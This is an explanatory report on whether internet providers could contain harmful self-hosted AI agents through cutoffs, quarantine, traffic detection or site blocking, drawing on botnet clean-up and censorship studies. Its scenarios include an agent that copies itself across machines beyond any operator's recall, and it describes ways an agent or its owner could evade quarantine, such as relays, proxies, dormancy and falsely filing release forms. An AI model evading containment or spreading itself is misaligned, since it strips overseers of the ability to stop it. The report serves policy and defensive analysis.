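# Can cutting network access stop self-hosted AI agents?

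## What is a self-hosted AI agent, and what does it need the network for?

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little human direction. A person gives it a goal, and it searches the web, runs code, sends messages or edits files until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. Its core component is a large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text and produces text. Most people use these models through companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which run them in data centres. However, some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers that determine what a model outputs. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without the developer. In a self-hosted agent, the agent program and the model both run on a computer that the operator controls.

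Self-hosting takes away the developer's usual way of shutting a model down. Members of the US Congress proposed several "kill switch" laws in 2026. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that risk catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. A developer can do that to a model in a data centre, but not to a copy on somebody else's desktop computer. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI also runs on laptops and phones, so anyone who wanted to shut it all down would have to find it all first.

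Another way to intervene is to cut the agent's network connection. An agent does much of its work over the internet, and an internet provider (a company that connects homes, firms or phones) can cut the connection on its own initiative or on a government's order. A network cutoff is any deliberate removal of internet access, whether from one machine, an area or a country. How much a cutoff hinders an agent depends on what the agent was using the connection for.

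### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text. An ordinary program around it does everything else, and the two work in a loop. One such program is OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers and can talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes a run as a fixed sequence. The program takes in a message and assembles the context, which consists of the instruction, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. It passes this context to the model for inference, the computation by which a trained model produces its output. The output is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* explains as a structured request to run a specific tool with given parameters. For a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls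 the model again.

A tool can do almost anything a program can. OpenClaw's *Local models*, a guide for people who run their own model, lists a browser, a messaging function and a scheduler among the default tools. The scheduler lets an agent start work when nobody is at the keyboard.

An agent might need the network because its model runs on somebody else's computer or, separately, because its tools have to reach somebody else's computer.

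### Three set-ups

The most common arrangement is probably an agent program that runs on the owner's laptop and uses a cloud model. On each pass through the loop, the program sends the context to a company's data centre and waits for the answer. The model provider can refuse the requests or close the account. People often call this self-hosting because the program runs at home, but it doesn't meet the definition above. There seems to be no published count of how many OpenClaw users work this way. The cost of the alternative suggests that most do, and freeCodeCamp treats a call to an outside model provider as the normal case.

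In the second set-up, the model is local too, and only the tools use online services. The program sends the same kind of request as before, but to 127.0.0.1, an address a computer uses to reach itself. The request never reaches the router, so no provider can intercept it. Moving from a cloud model to a local one takes little effort. According to Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals*, the company's Hermes Agent, a similar program, can send its model calls to OpenAI, Anthropic or a custom address. Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center* describes the change for a home user as choosing "local" in a settings menu and downloading a model.

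The third possibility is a fully offline system, in which the model, the program and everything the tools access are on one machine or a private network. An agent that sorts a photo archive or rewrites code in a local folder can work this way indefinitely.

The distinction between cloud-model and self-hosted agents is not sharp. OpenClaw documents a setup that uses a cloud model first and a local model as a fallback. The fallback is meant for outages, but it would presumably also take over if the model provider closed the user's account. In that case, a provider that cut off a harmful user would turn a cloud-model agent into a self-hosted one within seconds. Ollama, a widely used program for running models at home, creates a similar ambiguity. OpenClaw can use it with local models, Ollama's own cloud models, or both, so finding Ollama on a machine doesn't establish where the inference happens.

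### One task, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small shop tells an agent to find a cheaper supplier of cardboard boxes, order five hundred by email and pay the invoice.

| Step | With a cloud model | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the instruction and plan | Needs a connection | Works offline |
| Search the web for suppliers | Needs a connection | Needs a connection |
| Compare the prices it has saved | Needs a connection | Works offline |
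| Write the email | Needs a connection | Works offline |
| Send it and receive the invoice | Needs a connection | Needs a connection |
| Check the invoice against the quote | Needs a connection | Works offline |
| Pay on the bank's website | Needs a connection | Needs a connection |
| Enter the payment in a spreadsheet | Needs a connection | Works offline |

If the agent uses a cloud model, cutting network access stops the whole task at the next model call, even if that call only concerns a spreadsheet on the same disk. If the model runs locally, the cutoff blocks three of the eight steps, which are the ones that affect anyone else. Without them, no supplier learns of the order and no payment is made.

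The effect of a cutoff depends on its timing and on the agent's task. If the connection fails after the email has gone out, the boxes may already be on a lorry. If it fails just before, the mail program may hold the message in its outbox and send it when the connection returns, and an agent on a schedule can try again the next morning. A temporary cutoff then only causes a delay, which is useful mainly if somebody uses the time to deal with the machine. An agent with a local model and an instruction to encrypt every file on the household's disks needs no connection at any step.

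### What a home machine can run

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The gap is 8 index points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has widened slightly since October 2025.

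The true gap is probably larger than four months. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* acknowledges that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models, which its index therefore misses. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applies to Epoch's index, the gap is seven or eight months, which is still short. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful.

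But models of this class need more memory than an ordinary home computer has. Hardware Corner's *OpenClaw (local)* lists GLM-5, an earlier model in the GLM series, at 744 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 at a trillion. Inkling, an open model from the company Thinking Machines, is about as large, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes of memory before the model processes any text. Hardware Corner therefore recommends several graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation) or an Apple machine with 512 gigabytes. For running an agent comfortably, OpenClaw recommends at least two fully equipped Mac Studios or an equivalent GPU rig, which cost $30,000 or more. A single GPU with 24 gigabytes can handle only lighter prompts, and it runs them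 slowly.

Many people own a GPU like that one, and there are models that can run on it. *Install a local-first AI agent*, a guide by NVIDIA, which makes the cards, pairs OpenClaw with Qwen3.6 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. For cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes, it uses models of 9 to 12 billion parameters. Fedora Magazine's *Run your first local AI model on Fedora with Ollama* shows models of 7 to 8 billion parameters running on a laptop's ordinary processor. Each of these takes about 5 gigabytes of disk space.

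Small models seem to handle single tool calls better than full agent tasks. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemma 4 in three sizes on a MacBook. All three passed at least 13 of 14 checks on single tool calls. Only the smallest attempted the full agent loop, where it passed three of six checks, or five when it could write private notes first. Six checks prove very little, but the pattern is believable because one correct tool call is much easier than a long chain of them. It also matches Ellis's experience in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026). Ellis runs Qwen models in a small software business on a professional graphics card, which paid for itself within two or three months. Ellis still doesn't trust the model unsupervised because it falls into endless loops and makes things up, especially when compressed to fit on a consumer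 card.

Capable models can run on increasingly cheap hardware. Using data through August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that a model on one such card will match GLM 5.2, among the largest open models at the time of the talk, in roughly 18 months, though this is only one speaker's forecast. For now, a typical home agent is useful but erratic. It can still do harm, since someone who sends out ten thousand fraudulent invoices can tolerate a few hundred botched ones.

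### How many there are

Nobody has counted self-hosted agents. The best available figure is for Ollama servers that answer requests from outside. *Silent Brothers*, a study by Censys, a firm that scans the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found 175,108 of these servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Most were short-lived, with 36% appearing only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% were in China. By May, the security firm Cyera put the number of exposed servers at roughly 300,000, according to NewMaxx (2026).

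These numbers undercount self-hosted agents in one way. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan found only installations where someone had changed that setting. It also missed machines that run their models through other programs, such as LM Studio or llama.cpp.

These figures are also too high as a count of agents, because a model server isn't an agent. About 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calls, which SentinelLABS takes as a sign that their owners have set them up to act, but an agent program may or may not be using that support. Some machines may be counted more than once, because home internet addresses change from time to time. About a third of the servers were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies, which can switch them off. Another third were on telecom and residential networks, where self-hosted agents in the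 strict sense would be. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. At least hundreds of thousands of machines could host an agent, but there is no good estimate of how many do.

### From the home router to the rest of the internet

Data crosses the internet in packets, small chunks that each carry the numerical addresses, called IP addresses, of the sender and the destination. When the shop owner's agent opens a supplier's website, the computer first looks up the site's IP address in the Domain Name System (DNS), a worldwide directory that matches names such as example.org to IP addresses. Many homes use the DNS server that their internet provider runs.

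The computer then sends its packets to the home router. A household commonly shares one public address, so the laptop, the television and the agent all appear under the same address from outside. The internet provider knows which customer has which address at a given moment, but the supplier's web server doesn't have that information.

From the router, the packets travel by cable, fibre or radio into the provider's network. If the destination is another customer of the same provider, they may stay within that network. Otherwise the provider's routers pass them to a neighbouring network, which may pass them on again. The routers direct packets using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. Two networks may exchange traffic over a private link or at an exchange point, a building where many networks connect. Every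 independently run network has its own number, and the servers in the SentinelLABS count were spread over 4,032 such numbers.

Somebody could intervene at each of these places. A provider can disable one customer's line. The operator of a DNS server can refuse to answer for a certain name, but this doesn't stop an agent that already has the IP address. A network can withdraw its BGP announcements, which leaves other networks without a route to its addresses. An exchange point can disconnect a member. None of these measures reaches the whole internet. Vishal Misra, a computing expert at Columbia University, told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that there is "no central switch to flip". Misra was explaining why AI could not seize the internet, but the lack of a central switch also makes it hard for anyone to turn the internet off to stop an AI.

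### What a cutoff could achieve

A cutoff could "stop" an agent in four senses. The agent may no longer be able to act online, for example by sending email, moving money or attacking other computers. It may no longer be able to spread or coordinate, because its copies can't reach new machines or each other. It may no longer compute at all. Or it may be eradicated, with no running or stored copy left anywhere. Containment is a more modest aim, in which the agent can't act beyond its own machine or spread, though it may keep running there.

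A measure can produce one of these results without the others. If a provider disables a household's line, two infected computers can still coordinate over the home Wi-Fi. If the provider blocks only mail and payment services, the agent can't buy boxes, but its copies in other towns can stay in touch. When the line fails, an agent with a cloud model stops computing, while one with a local model continues as long as it has electricity.

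A network cutoff alone cannot eradicate a self-hosted agent. The model is an ordinary file, and its owner may keep a second copy on a backup disk in a drawer. Eradication requires someone to go to the machines and delete the files, or to persuade the owners to delete them. A cutoff can at most contain a truly self-hosted agent, and only while the cutoff lasts.

### Three cases

The difficulty also depends on how many machines there are and where they are. In case A, a harmful agent runs on one known machine in a household, and the owner refuses to stop it. For example, the agent might send fraudulent invoices, and victims' complaints have led to the address. This is technically the simplest case, because the provider can identify the line and disable it. The remaining difficulties are whether the evidence is good enough, who may order the disconnection, and whether the owner can reconnect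 through a mobile phone.

In Case B, several thousand machines in one country run the same harmful agent, perhaps because it was hidden in a popular download. This scale is plausible, since the SentinelLABS count implies more than 50,000 exposed servers in China alone. Somebody first has to find the machines across many providers, and many of the owners may not know that anything is wrong. A government might also consider disconnecting a region or the whole country, which would be absurd if only one household were involved.

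In case C, the agent copies itself from machine to machine around the world, and no operator remains to recall it. Researchers have tested parts of this in experiments. No single government has authority over all the machines, and a single missed machine could restart the spread. However, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CBS News that agents would have to obtain scarce advanced chips and would need human help to greatly expand their access to them.

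That objection is strongest for the most capable models. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 5-gigabyte model takes about seven minutes to copy, and an ordinary laptop can run it. A 500-gigabyte model takes eleven hours, and very few machines could run it. The self-hosted agents that could spread most easily in 2026 are therefore the least competent. If Osman is right about a single consumer card, this limit on the spread of more capable agents will weaken within a couple of years.

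## Could internet providers find and disconnect the machines that run agents?

Providers already restrict customers whose devices attack other people's devices, and they could treat a harmful agent the same way. The process usually starts with a complaint. Suppose a company receives a fraudulent invoice and works out the IP address of the computer that sent it. Public registries list which network holds each block of addresses, so the company can find out which provider to contact. The provider then checks its logs to see which customer had that address when the invoice was sent. It can warn the customer or, where the law allows, restrict or disable the connection.

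*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studies this process at a European provider with several million customers. The provider was dealing with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers, video recorders and other household devices. The hijacked devices form a botnet, a large group of machines under an attacker's control. Every day the provider received a list of the addresses of infected devices from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on compromised machines. Some of that data comes from honeypots, decoy machines that record whoever attacks them.

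When an address on the list belonged to a home broadband customer, the provider quarantined the connection, a restriction meant to last until somebody fixed the device. The customer could then reach only 41 approved sites, including clean-up tools, antivirus software, webmail and online banking. Attempts to visit any other site led to a page about the infection and how to remove it. Customers could restore the connection at once by filling in a form about what they had fixed, although the provider withdrew this option after two quarantines within 30 days. They could also ask the staff for help. If they did nothing, the quarantine ended after 30 days.

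This procedure would need changes before it could contain an agent. An agent that sends fraudulent invoices needs email and perhaps a bank, and both were on the approved list. The agent could probably also fill in the release form, since browsers are a standard tool in agent programs.

### Where the trail breaks

Changing IP addresses are mostly a problem for people outside the provider. Çetin and colleagues used the provider's logs to follow customers through address changes, and only 6 of the 343 customers they tracked had more than one address. A complaint with a wrong or missing time could still lead the provider to the wrong home.

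Shared addresses also make customers harder to identify. Some providers, especially mobile ones, put many customers behind one public address because IPv4 addresses, the older kind, are scarce. To tell these customers apart, the provider also needs the connection's port number, which many websites don't record. Even a correct match identifies only a household. The quarantine page for Mirai couldn't show customers which of their devices was infected, and the restriction applied to everyone who used the line.

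The address in the complaint may also belong to somebody else. If the agent sent its invoices through a webmail service, the victim may see only that service's address. Agents can also relay their traffic through a VPN, which is an encrypted connection through another computer, or a residential proxy, which is a service that passes traffic through other people's home devices. Some of those people don't know that the service uses their devices. If a provider quarantined one of these homes, the agent could continue through another.

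Finally, a customer who loses one connection can get another. A phone hotspot takes a minute to set up, and a new broadband contract takes days or weeks. A quarantine at one provider doesn't block a connection from another, and sometimes doesn't even block a different connection from the same provider. The provider that Çetin and colleagues studied never quarantined its mobile customers, business customers or the customers of its cheaper brand.

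### The quarantine experiment

Çetin and colleagues also ran a randomised trial at this provider from November 2017 to April 2018, assigning infected customers to one of three groups. The provider quarantined and emailed the first group, only emailed the second, and told the third nothing for 14 days. To see who was still infected, the researchers used Shadowserver's reports, honeypots and a darknet, a set of about 300,000 unused addresses where most incoming traffic comes from machines scanning for victims. They counted a customer as still infected at day 14 if they saw any sign of infection in the 21 days after the trial period.

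| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly worked better than doing nothing, but email made no measurable difference. Each group had about 40 customers, so the exact size of quarantine's effect is uncertain.

However, 74% of customers got rid of the infection without any notice, so the provider's action doesn't account for all of the 92%. The main reason seems to be that Mirai is usually stored in a device's working memory, so switching the device off and on removes it. This can't be the full explanation, because when the researchers rebooted vulnerable devices in a laboratory, Mirai reinfected most of them within an hour. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five had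 another infection in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Rebooting wouldn't remove an agent, because its program and model are files on a disk and its owner can set it to start with the computer. Quarantine would therefore probably clean up fewer than 92% of machines in two weeks. But a notice could name the agent's program and explain how to delete it. That could help customers avoid the mistake made by about a third of the quarantined Mirai customers, who ran a virus scanner on a PC to clean a camera or a storage box.

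The trial also provides no evidence about machines that nobody reported. On a typical day the darknet picked up about 150 infected addresses in the provider's network, while Shadowserver's list contained about a tenth as many. Mirai is unusually easy to notice because it constantly scans the internet for new victims and runs into honeypots and darknets. An agent that writes emails and visits ordinary websites would never contact them.

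Quarantine also costs the provider money. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got only an email. Of the 97 customers from before the trial, 18 complained that they couldn't work and 5 threatened to cancel their contracts. Noroozian, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, describes quarantine as effective but costly. Çetin and colleagues wrote when only a fraction of providers had a quarantine system, and suggested that governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections.

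### Owners who want to keep the agent

The people in the trial had no reason to keep Mirai, since it did nothing for them and removing it restored their internet connection. Of the 60 interviewed customers who remembered reading the notice, 22 had simply disconnected a device, and one claimed to have thrown it away.

An owner who makes money from a harmful agent can falsely state on the form that the problem is fixed, get the connection back and restart the agent. The provider's staff could not see whether a customer had removed Mirai, and they learned of a failure only when the address appeared in a later report. They would have the same problem with an agent, and its owner could also avoid another report by telling it to stay inactive for a few weeks or to use a relay.

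Quarantine therefore suits cases where the owner doesn't know the agent is running, for example because it came hidden in another program. If the owner is determined to keep the agent running, the provider would have to disable the line and keep it disabled. Even that would contain the agent only until the owner found another connection, so somebody would eventually have to stop the owner or seize the machine.

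### Why seizing a command server may not help

Cleaning up infected machines one by one is slow, so authorities and security companies have also targeted the servers that control botnets. In a simple botnet, each infected machine regularly contacts a command server for the operator's instructions, such as a target to attack or a batch of spam to send. If the authorities seize the server or take over its domain name, the machines keep requesting instructions but receive no new ones.

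A seizure also helps to find the infected machines. Investigators can replace the criminals' server with their own, called a sinkhole, and record every address that contacts it. Shadowserver's reports drew partly on sinkholes. One seizure can give providers in many countries a list of customers to quarantine. The malware stays on the machines, though, and some botnets don't depend on a server that can be seized, because infected machines pass orders directly to each other.

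A self-hosted agent may have no command server to seize, because nobody has to send it orders. An instruction to send fraudulent invoices can be stored in a text file on the same machine as the model. The model works out the next step on that machine, and the agent can choose new victims by searching the web.

But many agents would probably still depend on some central point. An operator who runs thousands of copies on other people's computers presumably wants something back, such as stolen passwords or money, and may want to send out updates. If the copies send what they collect to one server, the old method still partly works. It stops the deliveries and reveals the machines, although the agents can carry on with their last instructions.

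### Could a provider spot agents nobody has reported?

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can't read it. The provider can still see when packets travel, how large they are, which direction they go and, unless a VPN hides it, which address they go to. Researchers have trained programs to recognise AI systems from these patterns, and some of these programs have worked well.

For *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic between users and 50 online agents, such as tools for research or image creation. Their classifier named the right agent 86.7% of the time, but did somewhat worse when the traffic also included agents it had never seen. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 exchanges with 10 language models.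 They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, weighting each model equally, mainly from the pattern of bursts in which its answers arrived. The paper lists internet providers among the possible observers of such traffic.

These tests were easier than a provider's job. Pouryousef and colleagues gave the classifier recordings already cut into single exchanges, and every exchange came from a model on a known list. A home connection carries video calls, games and software updates at the same time, and usually no agent traffic.

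More importantly, both studies depend on exchanges with a remote model or agent, and a local model's reasoning creates no such traffic. In another test, Pouryousef and colleagues had groups of agents work together on tasks such as coding and bargaining, and identified the type of task from their traffic with up to 90.7% accuracy. But all the agents used a small Llama model on the researchers' own server, and the researchers recorded the traffic on that server's loopback interface, which carries data only within the machine. A home agent reaches its local model the same way, so the user's internet provider would not see this traffic.

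If the model runs locally, a provider can still see the traffic from the agent's tools. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 agent runs and tested how well existing methods could sort them into five kinds of activity, such as answering questions or misusing computer systems. They then removed all communication with the model, which left something close to what a provider would see if the model were local. Accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points on average, to between 39% and 63% depending on the method. So tool traffic reveals something about what an agent is doing. But every recording came from an agent, so the test doesn't show whether the methods could tell an agent from a person.

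A more basic reason to doubt that providers could find these machines is that an ordinary program can behave just like an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes such a program as a "behavioural twin", which does the same things as the agent but contacts a different service. A detector that looks only at behaviour has to treat both alike, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. In a small test on one Windows computer, two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. The paper's detector flagged none, because it also checked whether the program was contacting a known AI service.

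A provider can't use this solution to find self-hosted agents. The detector runs on the computer itself, where it can identify which program opened a connection, and a self-hosted agent doesn't contact an AI service for its reasoning. When the agent looks for a cardboard supplier, it visits the same websites a person would. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that finer timing details might distinguish real agents from other automated programs, but they didn't test this.

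The provider might notice a customer downloading a model, since a file of 5 or 500 gigabytes from a well-known model site is fairly conspicuous. But the provider can't tell from the download what the customer does with the model, and a model copied from a friend's disk doesn't pass through the provider's network.

Websites are in a better position than internet providers to spot agents. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a test in which code on a web page recorded agents' actions, and a classifier used them to identify which of 14 models was driving the agent. It scored up to 96% on a measure that combines missed cases and false identifications. The test assumed that the visitor was an agent. A site that suspected a harmful agent could still report the visitor's IP address to the internet provider, but the provider would then be acting on complaints again.

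### False alarms

Even a good detector would flag mostly the wrong households, because harmful agents would be rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 lines and 1,000 of them run the harmful agent. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 950 lines correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

| | Lines | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the harmful agent | 1,000 | 950 |
| Without it | 999,000 | 9,990 |
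| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged lines, or about 9%, have the agent. If the provider quarantined all the flagged lines, more than ten households without the agent would lose their connection for every household with it. For 90% of the flags to be right, the provider could have at most about 106 false alarms among the 999,000 lines without the agent, or roughly 1 in 9,500.

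No published test has come close to such a rate. Li and colleagues also tested 13 methods for telling malicious agent runs from harmless ones, using 189 harmless and 20 malicious runs. All 13 were right more than 90% of the time, but calling every run harmless would also score 90%. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless runs, or 1.1%. At those rates, about 7% of the flags in the example would be right.

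Five methods raised no false alarms in 189 harmless runs, but they caught at most 30% of the malicious runs. The harmless runs were also too few to show that the true false-alarm rate is below 1 in 9,500. A tester would need around 28,500 of them without a false alarm to be 95% confident of that.

Detection also depends on the type of harm. Four of the methods caught nearly all attacks on websites, which involve a lot of unusual traffic, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code. Fraudulent invoices would probably be similarly hard to detect, since an encrypted email with a false invoice looks much like one with a real invoice.

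Harmless agents would add to the false alarms. Suppose that 20,000 of the other lines run ordinary self-hosted agents, and that the detector can identify agents but not their purpose. It would then flag about 19,000 of them. Even if it never flagged a home without an agent, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. Repeated checks would produce more false alarms, because a household that passes one check might fail the next.

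A detector could be more useful for checking complaints. If the provider looked only at 2,000 lines that victims had reported, and half of these had the harmful agent, the same detector would flag 950 lines correctly and 10 wrongly. About 99% of its flags would be right, provided that the reported homes without the agent weren't unusually similar to those with it. More of the flags would be right because the complaints had narrowed the search to lines that were more likely to have the agent.

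### One household or several thousand machines

In case A, the single household with an unwilling owner, the provider could contain the agent quickly if the address in the complaints is really the agent's own. This would probably last only until the owner switched to a phone connection or another provider.

In case B, with several thousand machines in one country, the owners who don't know about the agent are much like the Mirai customers, so quarantine should work reasonably well on them, but finding their machines is harder. Suppose there are 5,000 machines. If providers found all of them and matched the 92% clean-up rate, 400 would still have the agent after two weeks. If reports covered only a tenth of the machines, as Shadowserver's did on a typical day with Mirai, about 4,540 would still have it. More reports would come in over time, but the agent could also spread.

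In case B, providers have the best chance of finding the machines if the copies have something in common, such as a server they all contact for updates. Providers can then search for connections to that server's address, which is far more reliable than guessing from traffic patterns. The website that distributed the infected file may also have a record of who downloaded it. A careful operator could avoid both weaknesses by using many servers and several download sites.

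Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) reach a gloomier conclusion in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In an appendix, they discuss how to track down "rogue" AI systems, for example through their IP addresses. In the optimistic scenario, a system has spread only to a few data centres that the authorities can easily find and shut off. In the pessimistic one, many copies run on home computers or across a botnet. They warn that tracking a system down "could be very difficult or effectively impossible". For systems that have spread widely, they suggest research into drastic measures such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, and leave open whether even those would work.

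That warning fits case A much less well than case C, where copies run around the world with no operator. Case B lies between them. Providers could probably disconnect many of the machines if the agent produced enough noticeable traffic or relied on a common server, but an agent that used a local model and produced little noticeable traffic could stay on most of them for a long time.

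## Could providers block only the services that agents use?

A provider that can't tell which homes run a harmful agent could use filtering, which leaves every line connected but blocks the destinations the agent needs. The provider then doesn't have to find the machines, but the block applies to all its customers, including the great majority who have no agent.

### Three ways to filter

A provider can filter by DNS if it runs the customer's DNS server. It then sees the name of each site the customer looks up, and can reply that the site doesn't exist or give a false address. *SAC127*, published by the Security and Stability Advisory Committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, describes this as technically simple and cheap. Blocking a name blocks everything under it but doesn't affect other sites on the same server.

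Customers can avoid a DNS block by using another company's DNS server, and encrypted DNS hides the lookup from the provider. But according to *Encrypted DNS --> Privacy?* (2019), a censor could guess lookups from traffic patterns and block them, though this would also block some other sites.

The provider can also filter by IP address. Encrypting a packet's contents doesn't hide its destination address. Blocking an address blocks every site hosted there, which may be one site or thousands. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined several security blocklists and found that almost half of the listed addresses hosted only one domain. Unrelated sites are blocked mainly when the address belongs to a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, which serves many websites from shared addresses.

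In the last method, the provider reads the site's name in the opening message of an encrypted connection and can then break the connection. The name is normally readable because a server with several sites needs it to choose the right security certificate, as Bortzmeyer explains in *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026). *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) reports tests in which connections to Instagram and Telegram failed immediately after the opening message, while connections to Google worked. This method can block one site at a shared address without blocking the others, but the provider needs equipment that inspects each connection.

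A standard published in March 2026, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), encrypts the opening message, so the provider sees only a generic name, such as the content delivery network's. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) points out that this doesn't hide a site with its own IP address, because the address identifies it. If several sites share an address, the provider has to block or allow them all. It could also refuse every connection that hides the name, but that would break some harmless ones.

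| Method | What the provider sees | What else it blocks | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | The name, if the customer uses the provider's DNS server | Everything under that name | Encrypted DNS hides the lookup |
| IP address | The destination of every packet | Every site at that address | None |
| Server name | The name in the opening message | Everything under that name | The new standard hides the name |

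Even a simple block depends on how each provider carries it out. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) found some DNS blocking in every European Union member state after the EU sanctioned Russian media, but the blocking varied between providers. Austrian providers started blocking certain domain names months after German ones did.

### Which services could a provider block?

Agents use the same mail, shopping, code and payment sites as people. A provider that blocked a webmail service to stop agents from sending fraudulent invoices would also block email for everyone else who uses that service.

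Blocking sites that offer models for download would at most make it harder for new users to start. It would not affect models that people already have or can copy from each other.

Even that effect may be patchy. In April 2024, *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested more than 59,000 DNS servers in Russia. TransTeleCom, one of the country's largest providers, was blocking llama.meta.com, the site for Meta's open-weight Llama models. Rostelecom and two other large companies weren't. The block was probably a by-product of Russia's ban on Meta's services, but a customer who wanted a model could have avoided it by switching provider.

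Blocking a cloud model's address would stop only the agents that depend on that model and have no local fallback. It would also stop every harmless use of the model.

The best target is a service that only the harmful agent uses, such as a server that sends updates to all the agent's copies. If this server has its own address, blocking it affects nobody else. The operator can respond by moving the server, putting it behind a content delivery network or publishing the updates on a popular website.

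Providers could also target copies of an agent that contact each other directly. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied a similar problem, how censors could block Snowflake, which helps people evade censorship by relaying their traffic through volunteers' connections. More than 80% of the relays were on internet providers' networks, and blocking these networks would affect fewer than 10% of the website domains studied. Blocking hosting networks would affect more than 80% of the domains but fewer than 15% of the relays.

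A provider could therefore block much of the traffic between homes without breaking many websites. This might make it harder for the copies in case C to coordinate, but it would also disrupt calls, games and file sharing that connect homes directly. The copies could still leave messages for each other on an ordinary website.

### Telegram, Spanish football and Piracy Shield

Governments and courts have ordered blocks on services that try to evade them. In 2018, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram. Telegram moved its traffic to Amazon and Google addresses, and the regulator blocked large ranges of them. Unrelated services stopped working, but most Telegram users could still send messages. The attempt failed because Telegram could change addresses faster than the regulator could block them without cutting off much of the web.

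Roskomnadzor later tried again, blocking voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025 and beginning to restrict Telegram as a whole on 10 February 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'*. Such restrictions usually slow a service until it is almost unusable.

In December 2024, a Barcelona court told providers to block addresses that carry illegal streams of matches in LALIGA, Spain's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by OONI, a non-profit that measures censorship, covers January to June 2026. OONI used connection tests from volunteers in Spain to find blocked addresses, then checked which of 9.2 million popular domains used them.

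About 554,500 domains, or roughly 6%, were at blocked addresses at some point. In many cases, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains within an hour. The affected domains included the Australian Senate's website, several Amnesty International sites and a registry of software that companies use to set up servers. The damage depended heavily on how each hosting company assigns addresses.

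| Company's main network | Affected domains | Blocked addresses | Average per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 501,305 | 2,218 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 18,592 | 1 | 18,592 |
| Amazon | 11,647 | 4,286 | 2.7 |

These figures may be too low, because OONI could detect a block only at addresses its volunteers had tested. But some of the domains had other addresses that may still have worked.

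The Spanish blocks did block some of their targets, since OONI's list of blocked domains includes several pirate streaming sites. But a year after the blocks began, Insider Sport (2026) noted that nobody had yet reported their effect on piracy.

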